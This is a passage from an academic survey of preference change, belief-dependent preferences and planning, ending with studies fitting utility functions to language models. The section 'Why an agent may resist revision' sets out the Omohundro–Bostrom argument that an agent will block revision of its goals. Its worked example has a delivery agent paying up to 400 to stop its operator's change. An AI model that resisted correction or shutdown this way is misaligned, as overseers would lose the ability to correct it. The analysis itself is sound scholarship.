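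If there are several ways to restore consistency, the agent picks the one that changes the fewest entries. Among equally small changes, it gives up preferences that depend on many others before those that depend on few. If a tie remains, the agent keeps only what the tied revisions have in common. In the traveller's case, the two rankings that reverse two comparisons agree only that Amsterdam is better than Cardiff. She therefore ends up with no preference between Bangkok and either of the other cities, and loses all the old preferences that the rule was meant to preserve.

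The system also represents changes of taste. A smoker prefers smoking to not smoking, and a peaceful life to one in which her friends nag her, but she believes she can't both smoke and have peace. She decides that peace matters more, and her preference for smoking becomes conditional. If she has peace, she would rather not smoke, but if her friends nag her anyway, she still wants a cigarette. After months without smoking, she finds cigarettes unpleasant and prefers not to smoke in either case. She has neither learned anything nor deliberated at this last step. The revision rule fits the new preference into her network, but it does not explain where the preference came from.

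### Preferences that follow from reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed an explanation of preference change in 2013. They distinguish the properties an option has from the properties that motivate the agent at a given moment. The agent has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, called the weighing relation. If M is the set of properties that currently motivate the agent, then x ≽ y exactly when the weighing relation ranks the set of x's properties in M at least as high as the set of y's properties in M.

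Joseph Raz gives the example of a choice between a career in law and one playing the clarinet. Suppose that law offers security, the clarinet offers creativity, and an office job offers neither. The chooser ranks having both security and creativity first, then creativity alone, then security alone, and having neither last.

| What motivates her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Security and creativity | Clarinet, then law, then the office job |
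| Only security | Law, then the clarinet and the office job equally |
| Only creativity | Clarinet, then law and the office job equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

She may therefore switch from music to law when the rent is due, even though she has learned nothing new about either career and still ranks properties the same way.

She may still have a fixed utility function at a deeper level, in which case nothing has really changed. We can certainly write one down. If we give the four sets of properties the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, a single function of careers and motivating properties yields all her preferences. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fixed tastes can explain changes of behaviour in general. For example, followers of fashion may always want social distinction and only change their minds about which clothes provide it. *Becker's thesis and three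 models of preference change* examines how widely this kind of explanation applies. In the strictest of its models, every change of preference comes from new information. In another, prior beliefs can also change, and in the most general one, fundamental desires can change too.

Treating the deeper function as the agent's real goal has an odd consequence. When our chooser works as a clarinettist and thinks only of security, her career scores 0, but if someone reminds her of creativity, it scores 2. An agent that tried to maximise this function would pay for the reminder, even though it does nothing to improve her career. A more natural interpretation is that the function describes how her preferences vary, and that at each moment she cares about careers and not about her score.

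Explaining every change by new information runs into another problem. Before an agent learns something, its estimate of an option's value should equal the average of the estimates it expects to have afterwards. Someone who is certain that she will lose her taste for bacon after a year without meat can't be expecting to discover that bacon is worse than she thinks, because then she would already value it less. To keep her utility function fixed, the modeller has to treat bacon after that year as a different outcome from bacon now. Dietrich and List object that this is psychologically implausible, because the agent would need beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of outcomes.

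Their own model also cannot explain some changes in preference. If the chooser ranked creativity alone below having neither property, no change in what motivates her could make her prefer the clarinet to the office job. To represent someone who disliked creative work and came to love it, we would have to change the weighing relation, and the model does not explain how that relation changes.

### Testing a claim about deliberation

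If any property can start or stop motivating an agent at any time, the agent can switch back and forth between choices almost freely. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, shows what an observer can test if they know which consideration the deliberation emphasises. The same person chooses from the same options before and after a prompt that gives no new information but draws attention to one of two kinds of consequence.

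Ertemel's example comes from Islamic economics. A household with money to spare can replace a working car with a new one, or keep the old car and give more to charity. We can add a compromise, a cheaper used car that leaves some money for charity. Buying the new car is best for comfort, keeping the old car is best for charity, and buying the used car is second-best for both.

Ertemel assumes that the household's choices follow one strict ranking before the prompt and one after it. Before the prompt, the household never prefers an option that is worse in one respect and no better in the other. The main assumption is that if a prompt about charity reverses the household's preference between two options, the newly preferred one must be better for charity. The prompt may also leave the ranking unchanged.

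Suppose the household initially ranks the used car first, the new car second and the donation last. The used car beats the new one and is also better for charity, so the prompt cannot reverse that comparison. It can reverse the other two. Three of the six possible rankings are then permitted:

- used car, new car, donation
- used car, donation, new car
- donation, used car, new car

After the prompt, the household may choose the used car or the donation from the full menu. If it chooses the new car, at least one of the assumptions is false.

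Choices that are each consistent with the model can also refute it in combination. Suppose the household, after the prompt, chooses the donation over the used car, and on another occasion chooses the new car over the donation. Together these choices imply that it prefers the new car to the used car, which is the only reversal the model forbids. An observer can therefore test the model without seeing a choice from every menu.

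If a series of prompts puts more and more emphasis on charity, every switch the household makes must improve charity at the expense of comfort, so it can never return to an option it has abandoned on a given menu. Dietrich and List's model allows such returns, because the chooser's attention could move from security to creativity and back, taking her from law to music and back to law. A return to an abandoned option would show that the prompts had not simply strengthened one consideration.

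The test does not cover deliberation that uncovers new consequences, because value estimates can then rise and fall as the agent thinks. A failed test also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Ertemel proves theorems and reports no data.

### Choosing before a preference changes

An agent that foresees a change in its preferences has to decide whether to act on its current preferences or its later ones. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, compares two cases. In the first, a man reads a travel brochure late one evening and wants a holiday that costs €3,000. He can decide now to book it in the morning, or he can sleep on it. If he sleeps on it, there is a 50% chance that he will no longer want the holiday. In the second, he is about to walk down a street where traders sell ornate goods that he thinks are worth less than €5. He can ignore the traders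 or listen to them. If he listens, there is a 50% chance that they will persuade him to want the goods.

Many people would sleep on the holiday decision but ignore the traders, even though both cases have the same decision tree. One option preserves the man's present preference, and the other gives it a 50% chance of reversing. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if he now prefers it and 0 otherwise. Preserving the preference is then worth 1 and risking a change is worth 0.5, so by his present utilities he should both commit to the holiday and ignore the traders. We could instead judge each outcome by the preference he will have when he makes the final choice. Then every option is worth 1, because he always gets what he wants at the time. Neither method gives him a reason to choose differently in the two cases.

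Spohn also gives a less convincing pair of cases about beliefs. A patient can take a test that may reveal whether he needs treatment, while a traveller may forget one of two possible departure times for a train. According to Spohn, these cases also share a tree, although it is sensible to take the test and foolish to risk forgetting. But in that tree the agent only ever becomes certain of the truth, which is what a test should achieve but would happen only by luck when someone forgets. With Spohn's utilities, the test raises the expected value from 0 to 1, while the risk of forgetting lowers it from 0 to −1 if the traveller is equally likely to forget either time, regardless of which is correct. Ordinary probabilities can therefore distinguish these two cases, but they cannot distinguish the holiday from the market.

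Economists usually recommend sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what its later selves will do and picks the best option given those predictions. A rival rule, resolute choice, lets the agent settle its later decisions in advance. Spohn considers both rules reasonable in some cases, but argues that the decision tree does not contain the information needed to choose between them.

Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the change would leave the man better or worse placed to decide. He will be more sober in the morning than he was with the brochure in his hands, whereas the traders will put him under pressure. This judgement need not be objective, since another person might value a rare moment of excitement more than dull sobriety. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) turns the idea into a decision rule that includes the agent's own assessment of how favourable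 each possible change would be.

Cadilhac and colleagues handle the two cases by adding a feature to the network. The man prefers acting on reason to acting on impulse, so he would rather wait if he wants the holiday and would rather not listen if he does not want the traders' goods. This produces the right choices, but only because the modeller has already encoded the judgements that waiting is reasonable in one case and listening unreasonable in the other.

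### Giving weight to past and future selves

Nearly everyone's values change in the course of a life, as Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes. Pettigrew's own answer to the problem of choice treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and averages their utilities. The value of an outcome o is

U(o) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(o),

where uᵢ is the utility function of self i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. *choosing for changing selves i* gives moral reasons for counting the other selves. Future selves have to live with the decision, and past selves may have made sacrifices that put the present self where it is.

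Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child expects parenthood to change her values. The last column gives the utility of each outcome for the future self who would live with it.

| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a parent | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Staying childless | 5 | 6 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, parenthood is worth 5.2 and staying childless 5.8. If the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, parenthood is worth more, at 6.4 compared with 5.9. The answer also depends on how we compare the selves' utilities, which is as hard as comparing those of different people. If we double the numbers on the future parent's scale, parenthood is worth 8.8 even with the first set of weights. Pettigrew therefore needs some further way to compare utilities between selves.

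The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty. If nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, a person deciding whether to have a child cannot assign a utility to being a parent. Critics reply that she could learn a good deal by asking parents.

Averaging does not solve Spohn's problem. If the man's later self has weight w, the outcome in which his preference reverses and he chooses accordingly is worth w, so sleeping on the holiday decision is worth 0.5 + 0.5w. That is never more than 1, the value of committing now. Waiting could come out ahead only if the model included a later self who regrets the booking, or some measure of how well placed each self is to judge.

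A person's later approval of a change in their preferences is also weak evidence that the change was for the better. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, judge a nudge by whether the people nudged approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed that a nudge that changes someone's values may itself cause this approval, and Pettigrew looks for a different test for such cases. Designers who alter an artificial agent's preferences face the same problem, since the alteration may be the only reason the agent approves of it.

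### Why an agent may resist revision

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function has a reason to keep that function. Stephen Omohundro made this argument about artificial agents in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later included the preservation of present goals among the aims that agents with very different final goals would share. It runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks possible futures by its present utility function, u.
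2. It predicts that if a different function, v, replaces u, its later choices will maximise v.
3. Measured by u, choices that maximise v are never better than choices that maximise u, and they are often worse.
4. Other things being equal, the agent therefore has no reason to welcome the replacement, and it has a reason to prevent it whenever the choices would be worse.

Suppose an agent that plans deliveries cares only about speed. It assigns a utility of 10 to its fast route and 6 to its quiet route. The operator intends to revise its preferences so that it will take the quiet route for the next hundred deliveries. Under the agent's present utility function, the revision would reduce utility by 4 per delivery, or 400 in total, so the agent would accept any smaller loss to block it.

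In the expected utility model, the same agent that often opposes new goals would welcome free information, as the patient welcomes his medical test, because better beliefs help it get what it already wants.

The argument applies only if the agent foresees the revision and cares about what happens after it. The diner did not foresee the effect of turmeric, so she could not have set out to protect her preference for fish from it, although she could have refused all unfamiliar food. An agent that cares only about the present delivery has no reason to block a revision that takes effect tomorrow. Accepting the revision is also better if the operator will otherwise shut the agent down, because deliveries after the revision are worth 6 each and deliveries that never take place are worth 0. The agent would still prefer to avoid both revision and shutdown.

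A built-in revision rule does not remove an agent's motive to prevent new preferences. Cadilhac and colleagues' rule specifies how an agent should fit a new preference into its network, but an agent could follow the rule perfectly and still, when planning ahead, try to avoid acquiring such preferences.

Pettigrew's averaging weakens the agent's resistance to revision, but it can also give the agent a reason to seek revision. Suppose the revised agent would value the quiet route at 10 and the fast one at 6, and that the agent gives its later self weight w. Keeping its current preferences is worth 10 per delivery and accepting the revision is worth 6 + 4w, so some resistance remains unless w is 1. If the revised function valued the quiet route at 20, the revision would be worth 6 + 14w. Any w above 2/7 would then give the agent a reason to seek the revision, simply because its later self would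 assign a higher value to the route it prefers.

Spohn's proposal lets an agent welcome changes that it judges favourable, as the man does when he waits overnight before deciding on the holiday. But the agent might also want to protect its judgement of which changes are favourable. For example, the man could sensibly refuse a drug that would make him trust every passing impulse.

Designers can also have the agent update its beliefs instead of its preferences. If the delivery agent's deeper goal is to use whatever route the operator wants, a request for quiet deliveries is new information, and the agent has no reason to resist it. This works as long as the designers specified the deeper goal correctly. If they didn't, the original argument applies again, and the agent has a reason to resist their attempts to correct that goal.

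As Thornley concedes, an agent with incomplete preferences might not mind a revision that only ranks options it had not yet ranked. But Sartre's student would have a reason to resist a change that made him choose a less useful post with the Free French over a more useful one, because he already prefers the more useful one.

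## Preferences that depend on beliefs and plans

A preference can depend on what somebody expected to happen, even if the expectation has no effect on the material result. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe a taxi passenger who feels guilty when she lets people down. Her utility is

(money she keeps) − θ × (amount by which her tip falls short of what the driver expected),

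where θ measures her sensitivity to guilt and a generous tip counts as no shortfall. If θ is above 1, every dollar she holds back from the expected tip costs her more in guilt than she saves. She therefore tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects, perhaps $2 in one country and $5 in another.

Wanting to give a tip that depends on what the driver expects differs from preferring fluoride toothpaste because of a belief about cavities. A $2 tip divides the money the same way whatever the driver expected. If a utility function depends only on the amounts the tipper and driver end up with, its ranking of the possible tips is fixed, so it cannot make the best tip vary with the driver's expectations.

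### Surprise and guilt

In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti gave the example of a woman who will send a friend either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him, so she prefers to send whichever he doesn't expect.

Suppose someone wants to surprise her friend with one of two gifts. She never wants to send the gift he is sure of, so his expectations can be correct, and leave her with no reason to change her mind, only if she sends each gift with probability 1/2. Whatever fixed utilities we gave the two gifts, at least one would be best, and she would be willing to send it even if he had predicted it. Her utility therefore has to depend on his beliefs as well as on the gift. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti called games with such utilities psychological games.

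Standard game theory can represent some concerns about other people's beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) gives the example of a student who has to answer a yes-or-no question in front of a classmate. A correct answer is worth 5 to her and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if the classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if he does. If she has no idea of the answer, a guess is worth 0 on average when the classmate doesn't know it and −5 when he does, so she guesses only when he doesn't. A standard model can represent her preferences because the classmate's belief is about a fact that was settled before she chose. But when someone chooses a gift for a friend, the friend's belief about the gift is about the choice itself, which is not part of the state in a standard model. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* therefore adds each player's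 intended choice to the description of the state and allows the actual choice to differ from it.

The general form of the utility function is

u(z, α),

where z is everything that happens in the game, including the material payoffs, and α lists all the players' beliefs about how the game will go. The theory of 1989 allowed utility to depend only on a player's beliefs at the start of the game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended it to beliefs that change during play, to other people's beliefs and to the agent's own plans. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, treat a plan as a set of beliefs about one's own future actions, so an agent can plan one thing and do another.

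Preferences that depend on other people's beliefs cause little mathematical difficulty. In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, Bob can take $4 or share it equally with Ann, and his utility falls by θ for every dollar by which she gets less than she expected. If she thought he would share with probability p, she expected $2p. Taking the money is worth 4 − 2θp to him and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if θp is at least 1. He can't observe p, but he can estimate it like any other unknown fact and maximise expected utility as usual.

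Bob can also learn about p from what Ann does. Suppose she could have ended the game with $1 each but let him choose instead. If she cares only about money, she must have expected at least $1 from him, so p is at least 1/2. Bob will then share whenever θ is at least 2.

### Buying what one planned to buy

An agent whose utility depends on its own plan is harder to model, because the plan affects which action is best and the agent forms the plan by working out which action is best. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) studies this problem for people who weigh losses more heavily than gains. Each outcome has an ordinary value, plus a gain or loss relative to what the person expected. The person assesses gains and losses separately for goods and for money. A gain of x adds ηx to utility and a loss of x subtracts ηλx, where η is the weight on gains and losses,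 and λ is the factor by which losses count more than gains.

Suppose a shopper values an item at 100 and knows its price is p, and let η = 1 and λ = 2. Her utility depends on her plan as follows.

| | She buys | She doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She planned to buy | 100 − p | p − 200 |
| She planned not to buy | 200 − 3p | 0 |

If she carries out her plan, she gets what she expected, so only the ordinary value counts. If she planned to buy and doesn't, she gains the p she had expected to spend but loses an item worth 100, and that loss counts double. If she planned not to buy and does, the ordinary value is 100 − p, the unexpected item adds another 100, and the unexpected spending subtracts 2p.

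Suppose two shoppers have the same tastes and face the same price of 100. The one who planned to buy gets 0 from buying and −100 from not buying, so she buys. The one who planned not to buy gets −100 from buying and 0 from not buying, so she doesn't buy.

We can find the full range of prices at which this happens by comparing the entries in each row:

1. The plan to buy confirms itself if 100 − p ≥ p − 200, which means that p is at most 150.
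2. The plan not to buy confirms itself if 0 ≥ 200 − 3p, which means that p is at least 66.67.

She will carry out either plan if the price is between about 67 and 150. For an item worth v, the bounds are v(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) and v(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). If losses count no more than gains (λ = 1), both bounds equal v and her plan makes no difference.

We therefore have to find a plan that this shopper would want to carry out once she expects to carry it out, rather than write down her preferences first and then look for her best action. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium, and there may be several. A shopper who can choose among them should choose the one with the highest utility. Planning to buy at price p gives her a utility of 100 − p and planning not to buy gives her 0, so she buys only if the price is below 100, as a shopper without loss aversion would. At a price of 120,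 she would still want to buy if she expected to, but she would be 20 worse off than if she had planned not to buy.

Loss aversion thus does not affect her behaviour when she knows the price and has chosen her plan well, but it does when the price is a surprise. Suppose she is sure that she will buy the item for 60, and the dealer then raises the price. Refusing now means losing an item she already counted on, so she will pay up to 120. In general, she will pay up to 100 plus a third of the price she expected. If the dealer had promised a price of 30, she would pay only up to 110, because the higher price would look worse by comparison. Kőszegi and Rabin note that some car dealers use this tactic. With it, the dealer can get her to pay more than the item is worth to her, even though her preferences have no gaps or cycles at any one time.

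The chance of a bargain has a similar effect. Suppose she expects the item to be free with probability q and otherwise far too expensive, and then finds an intermediate price. She will pay up to (200 + 100q)/3, which is about 67 if she had no hope of getting the item and about 83 if she thought she had an even chance.

Some evidence suggests that expectations matter more than ownership. Owners often demand more for an object than other people would pay for it. In a field experiment, John List found this effect among inexperienced traders of sports cards, but a much smaller one among experienced traders. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that experienced traders expect to part with what they have just acquired, so selling it doesn't feel like a loss. The finding fits their theory, but it could also arise because experience teaches traders to ignore their feelings about losses.

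### Plans that an agent cannot carry out

An agent may not follow the plan that is best in advance. Suppose the item is equally likely to be free or to cost 50, and losses count eight times as much as gains. Never buying is worth 0. Buying whatever the price has an average ordinary value of 75, but comparing each price with the other reduces this to −12.5. The agent would therefore prefer to plan never to buy.

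But she knows that she would take the item if it were free. Once she expects to own it at least half the time, going without it would be so painful that she would pay 50 for it. The only plan she would carry out is to buy at both prices, which leaves her worse off than if the shop were closed. This result depends on very strong loss aversion. If losses count only double, buying at both prices is worth 62.5 and is her best plan.

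Saving money can create the same problem even with milder loss aversion. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) consider someone who divides her wealth between two periods and would do best to spend half in each. When the first period comes, spending a little more than planned is a pleasant surprise, but having less to spend later is bad news. If losses count twice as much as gains, and news about the future counts less than half as much as news about the present, the pleasant surprise outweighs the bad news. She can foresee this, so she cannot credibly plan to spend half in each period.

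Sometimes an agent has no definite plan that it would still prefer once it expected to follow it. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents or a bet with an even chance of $2 or nothing. It values each outcome at its winnings minus four times its disappointment, which is the part of any shortfall from its expected winnings that exceeds 50 cents.

- If it plans to take the 50 cents, it expects 50 cents. Losing the bet would not disappoint it, so the bet is worth $1 and it wants to switch.
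- If it plans to bet, it expects $1. Losing would now cost it 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the bet is worth 0 and it prefers the 50 cents.

The only plan it would carry out is to choose each option half the time. It then expects 75 cents, and both options are worth 0.5.

### Plans as filters

In these models, a plan changes how good the outcomes are. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, set out in 1987, a plan instead changes which options the agent considers. A traveller who has decided on a weekend in Cardiff can stop comparing cities and think about trains. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that such a plan is usually sketchy at first and that the agent has to fill in the details in time. The agent's plans must also fit together and fit its beliefs, and it needs a special reason to give one up.

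*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this view into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. The agent's existing plans set the problems it works on, such as how to get to Cardiff. It reasons about means to find possible solutions, and it may also notice new opportunities. A filter normally removes options that conflict with its plans, such as a concert in London on the same weekend, but an override lets through those that look important enough. The agent weighs only the options that remain.

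Planning in stages can greatly reduce the number of options an agent has to consider. Suppose the traveller has four cities to choose from, and each has five possible journeys, ten hotels and ten outings. That makes 2,000 complete trips. If she settles the city first, then the journey, the hotel and the outing, she considers only 29 options. But she has to choose the city using a rough estimate of what the rest of the trip will be like, so she may miss the best combination.

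If she ignores a good offer from Lisbon, an observer cannot tell whether she would feel giving up Cardiff as a loss or has not considered Lisbon. Asking her to compare the two might help. If she then switches, the filter probably explains why she ignored the offer, whereas an agent like Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper could still refuse after careful thought.

A plan can also guide an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Once Sartre's student has decided to stay with his mother, he can start arranging her care without first ranking staying above leaving. His plan gives him a reason to continue, much as Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on the options it has turned down.

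### Pollock's loop

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock describes an agent that forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, makes plans to improve it, and acts on them. Its actions change the world, and the cycle starts again.

The agent uses its values twice in this loop, first to pick goals and then to decide whether a plan for reaching a goal is worth adopting. These judgements can differ. For example, an agent may want a bowl of vanilla ice cream that a friend will give her only if she eats a dill pickle first. This plan achieves her goal, but the ice cream is worth much less to her after the pickle. Plans also affect one another, so the agent has to judge a new plan by how it changes the value of its whole set of plans.

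Pollock argues that a realistic agent cannot compute the best action for every possible situation. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, they could combine in about 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Goals make the problem manageable by limiting the agent to the few plans worth constructing.

The same reasoning leads Pollock to reject a stored preference ranking as the basis of an agent's values. If 150 features of a situation matter to an agent, they can combine in about 10⁴⁵ ways, far too many to rank. An agent that stores a number for each feature and normally adds them up needs only 150 numbers, plus a separate entry for each exception, such as ice cream after a pickle. This saves space only if exceptions are rare. The agent can compute preferences from these numbers as it needs them, which reverses von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation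 of numbers from preferences.

The numbers cannot all be built in, because a sophisticated agent has to learn the concepts it applies them to. The agent's current desires cannot determine them either. Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad but then finds she hates the flights, the food and being surrounded by strangers. Her desire rested partly on a mistake about what she would like, so she has reason to drop it.

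In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, Pollock concludes that an agent with limited resources should choose its actions by choosing plans, but should not aim for the best possible plan. It should keep a working set of plans and change part of it whenever it finds an improvement. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, Hitchcock considers Pollock's model better than Bratman's, but criticises it as solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial.

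### When to reconsider a plan

An agent that reopened every decision whenever it learned something would lose most of the time and effort that planning saves. If it never reconsidered, it would keep following plans that could no longer work, such as waiting for a cancelled train. In principle, it should reconsider when the expected improvement exceeds the utility lost by deliberating. Suppose an evening spent looking at other holidays lowers the traveller's utility by 2 units and has a 10% chance of finding a holiday that is better by 15. The expected gain is 1.5, which is less than 2, so she should keep her plan. If a rail strike raises the chance to 60%, the expected gain is 9 and she should look again.

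But estimating these numbers also takes thought. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, review several ways for an agent to control how much it deliberates. With any method, checking whether to deliberate must take much less effort than the deliberation it might prevent. The traveller could reopen the question only if her plan becomes impossible, or if a conflicting offer is far better in some respect she can see at a glance, such as price. She would then miss some improvements that only careful comparison would reveal.

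### Writing beliefs into outcomes

Formally, a modeller can give all these agents fixed utility functions by treating "no item, having expected one" and "no item, having expected none" as different outcomes, just as a defender of independence can redescribe the outcomes in Allais's example. This works because u(z, α) is itself a fixed function of what happens and what people believe.

However, the standard methods of measuring utility are harder to apply when preferences depend on beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires, for each outcome, an option that yields it for certain, but nobody can offer a person a surprise that she is certain to receive. Such an option is impossible, like Savage's lemonade for hot weather on a cold day.

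Another way to keep ordinary game theory is to invent a player. We could pretend that the friend waiting for a gift makes a guess and is rewarded for accuracy, and then let the sender's utility depend on that guess. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that this works for some games, but object that it misdescribes the situation and draws attention away from what passive observers know. They also point out that nobody has shown it works for every psychological game of interest.

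The greatest drawback of letting preferences depend on beliefs and plans is that the model becomes harder to test. If a modeller may add any belief to an outcome and give the result any utility, the model can fit every choice, which is the triviality objection again. Even the shopping model allows both buying and not buying at prices between 67 and 150 if we don't know what the shopper planned. It still rules out some behaviour, because the same η and λ must explain her choices at every price. She must always buy below 67 and never above 150. But the modeller also has to decide when her expectations formed. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their model makes different predictions for someone who has thought about the purchase for weeks and someone who first considers it in the shop.

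Experimenters can narrow these choices by measuring beliefs. In 2000 Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy asked recipients how much they expected to get, and asked givers to guess the answers. Givers who thought recipients expected more tended to give more, as they would if guilt motivated them. But people who are generous for other reasons may assume that others expect generosity. Later experiments therefore varied the givers' beliefs directly. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that researchers still debate whether guilt or a plain dislike of breaking promises better explains why people keep them.

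A dice experiment provides a test that doesn't require measuring beliefs. Participants roll a die in private and earn the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. If everyone were honest, about 17% would report a five, and if everyone cared only about money, all would. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi found that 35% reported a five and 25% a four. This fits a model in which people dislike being thought cheats. If an observer trusted everyone, reporting a five would raise no suspicion, so people would lie. If everyone reported a five, the observer would suspect them all, and anyone who minded this enough would report a lower number.

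The model also predicts that partial lies will disappear if the observer can see the roll, because a small lie is then as visible as a large one. Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this in 2018, and reports moved towards either the truth or the maximum. A utility function over money and honesty alone would predict no change, since the observer's knowledge affects neither the payment nor whether the report is true.

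## How well the representations fit language models

Experimenters can ask a person the same question only a few times, but they can ask a language model thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation, and can reorder or reword the options. Most of these experiments use forced choice, in which a prompt describes two options, labelled A and B, and the model has to answer with one letter.

### Fitting one utility function

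In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, which included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They fitted a random utility model, which gives each outcome a fixed score, adds random noise to both scores in every comparison, and selects the outcome with the higher total. The choices were largely transitive, and they were more coherent in larger and more capable language models. Developers had not intended some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

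Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four lists. Three lists concerned saving lives, one of people of various religions, one of people of various nationalities, and one of animals of various species. The fourth contained political policies. They fitted 28 utility functions, one for each model and list, and tested each on choices not used in the fitting. On average, the functions predicted 94.4% of these choices correctly, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

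High scores on this measure are easy to get, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to predict. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, of which only 49 are neighbours in a ranking. A fitted ranking that got every neighbouring pair wrong and every other pair right would still score 96%. High accuracy therefore shows that one ranking summarises the choices well, but it does not rule out cycles among outcomes that are close together.

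A good fit also does not reveal what is inside the model. A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next, then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to a random utility model. Adding a particular kind of noise to each score and picking the highest total gives exactly the same probabilities. Within a single prompt, a utility function therefore fits any language model's one-letter answer, whatever produced the scores. The fit is informative only if the same utilities also fit the model's answers to other prompts.

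Buchanan and Foster tested this on 12 models that answered without reasoning first. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. Averaged over both orders of presentation, every model's choices favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Transitivity held in 86% to 100% of the groups of three portfolios that tested it. A simple utility function with one parameter for risk aversion fitted most models well, and all 12 were risk averse. These options are much easier to rank than political outcomes, because each consists of two numbers.

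### Utilities that do not motivate

If a fitted utility function describes a model's goals, it should also predict the model's behaviour outside the choices it was fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman told each of their seven models that it was entering a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of each prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

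Other pairs of prompts checked whether anything could change the quality of the writing. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | No such plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
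| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second row shows that the models could write better, so the lack of an effect does not mean they were already at their limit. They also responded to the promised outcome, since they wrote worse for harmful causes. They may still have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, or put the same effort into any acceptable cause. Even so, an agent that maximises a utility function over outcomes should work harder for a better outcome if it believes that its work affects which outcome occurs. In this experiment, the fitted utilities described only how the models chose between descriptions.

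Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs instead. Their prompts told a model to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or lost computing capacity, with an intensity from 0 to 10. Another version offered free time for picking 2. Across eight models and six consequences, 26 of the 48 combinations showed no trade-off, and only four or five showed what Mikaelson and colleagues count as coherent preferences. But the absence of a trade-off doesn't show that a model lacks preferences. A model that always picks 3 has consistent preferences if it cares only about points, as the prompt told it to.

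Models' choices look more like preferences when they are about which task to do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models pick between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a disposition to pick one task over another directly affects what the model does next, whereas a ranking of distant outcomes affects a model's writing only if the model connects those outcomes to the writing.

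### Several orderings in one model

Intransitive choices might be noise around one ranking or a sign that no single ranking exists. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models made repeated choices among 50 items in each of four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
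- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, from the Moral Machine experiment
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Any random utility model satisfies this condition if its noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for each, because A's utility lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

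Real data will break the condition slightly by chance, so Chawla and colleagues needed a benchmark:

1. They ordered the items by average win rate and calculated, for every group of three, how far the share for the outer pair fell short of the requirement.
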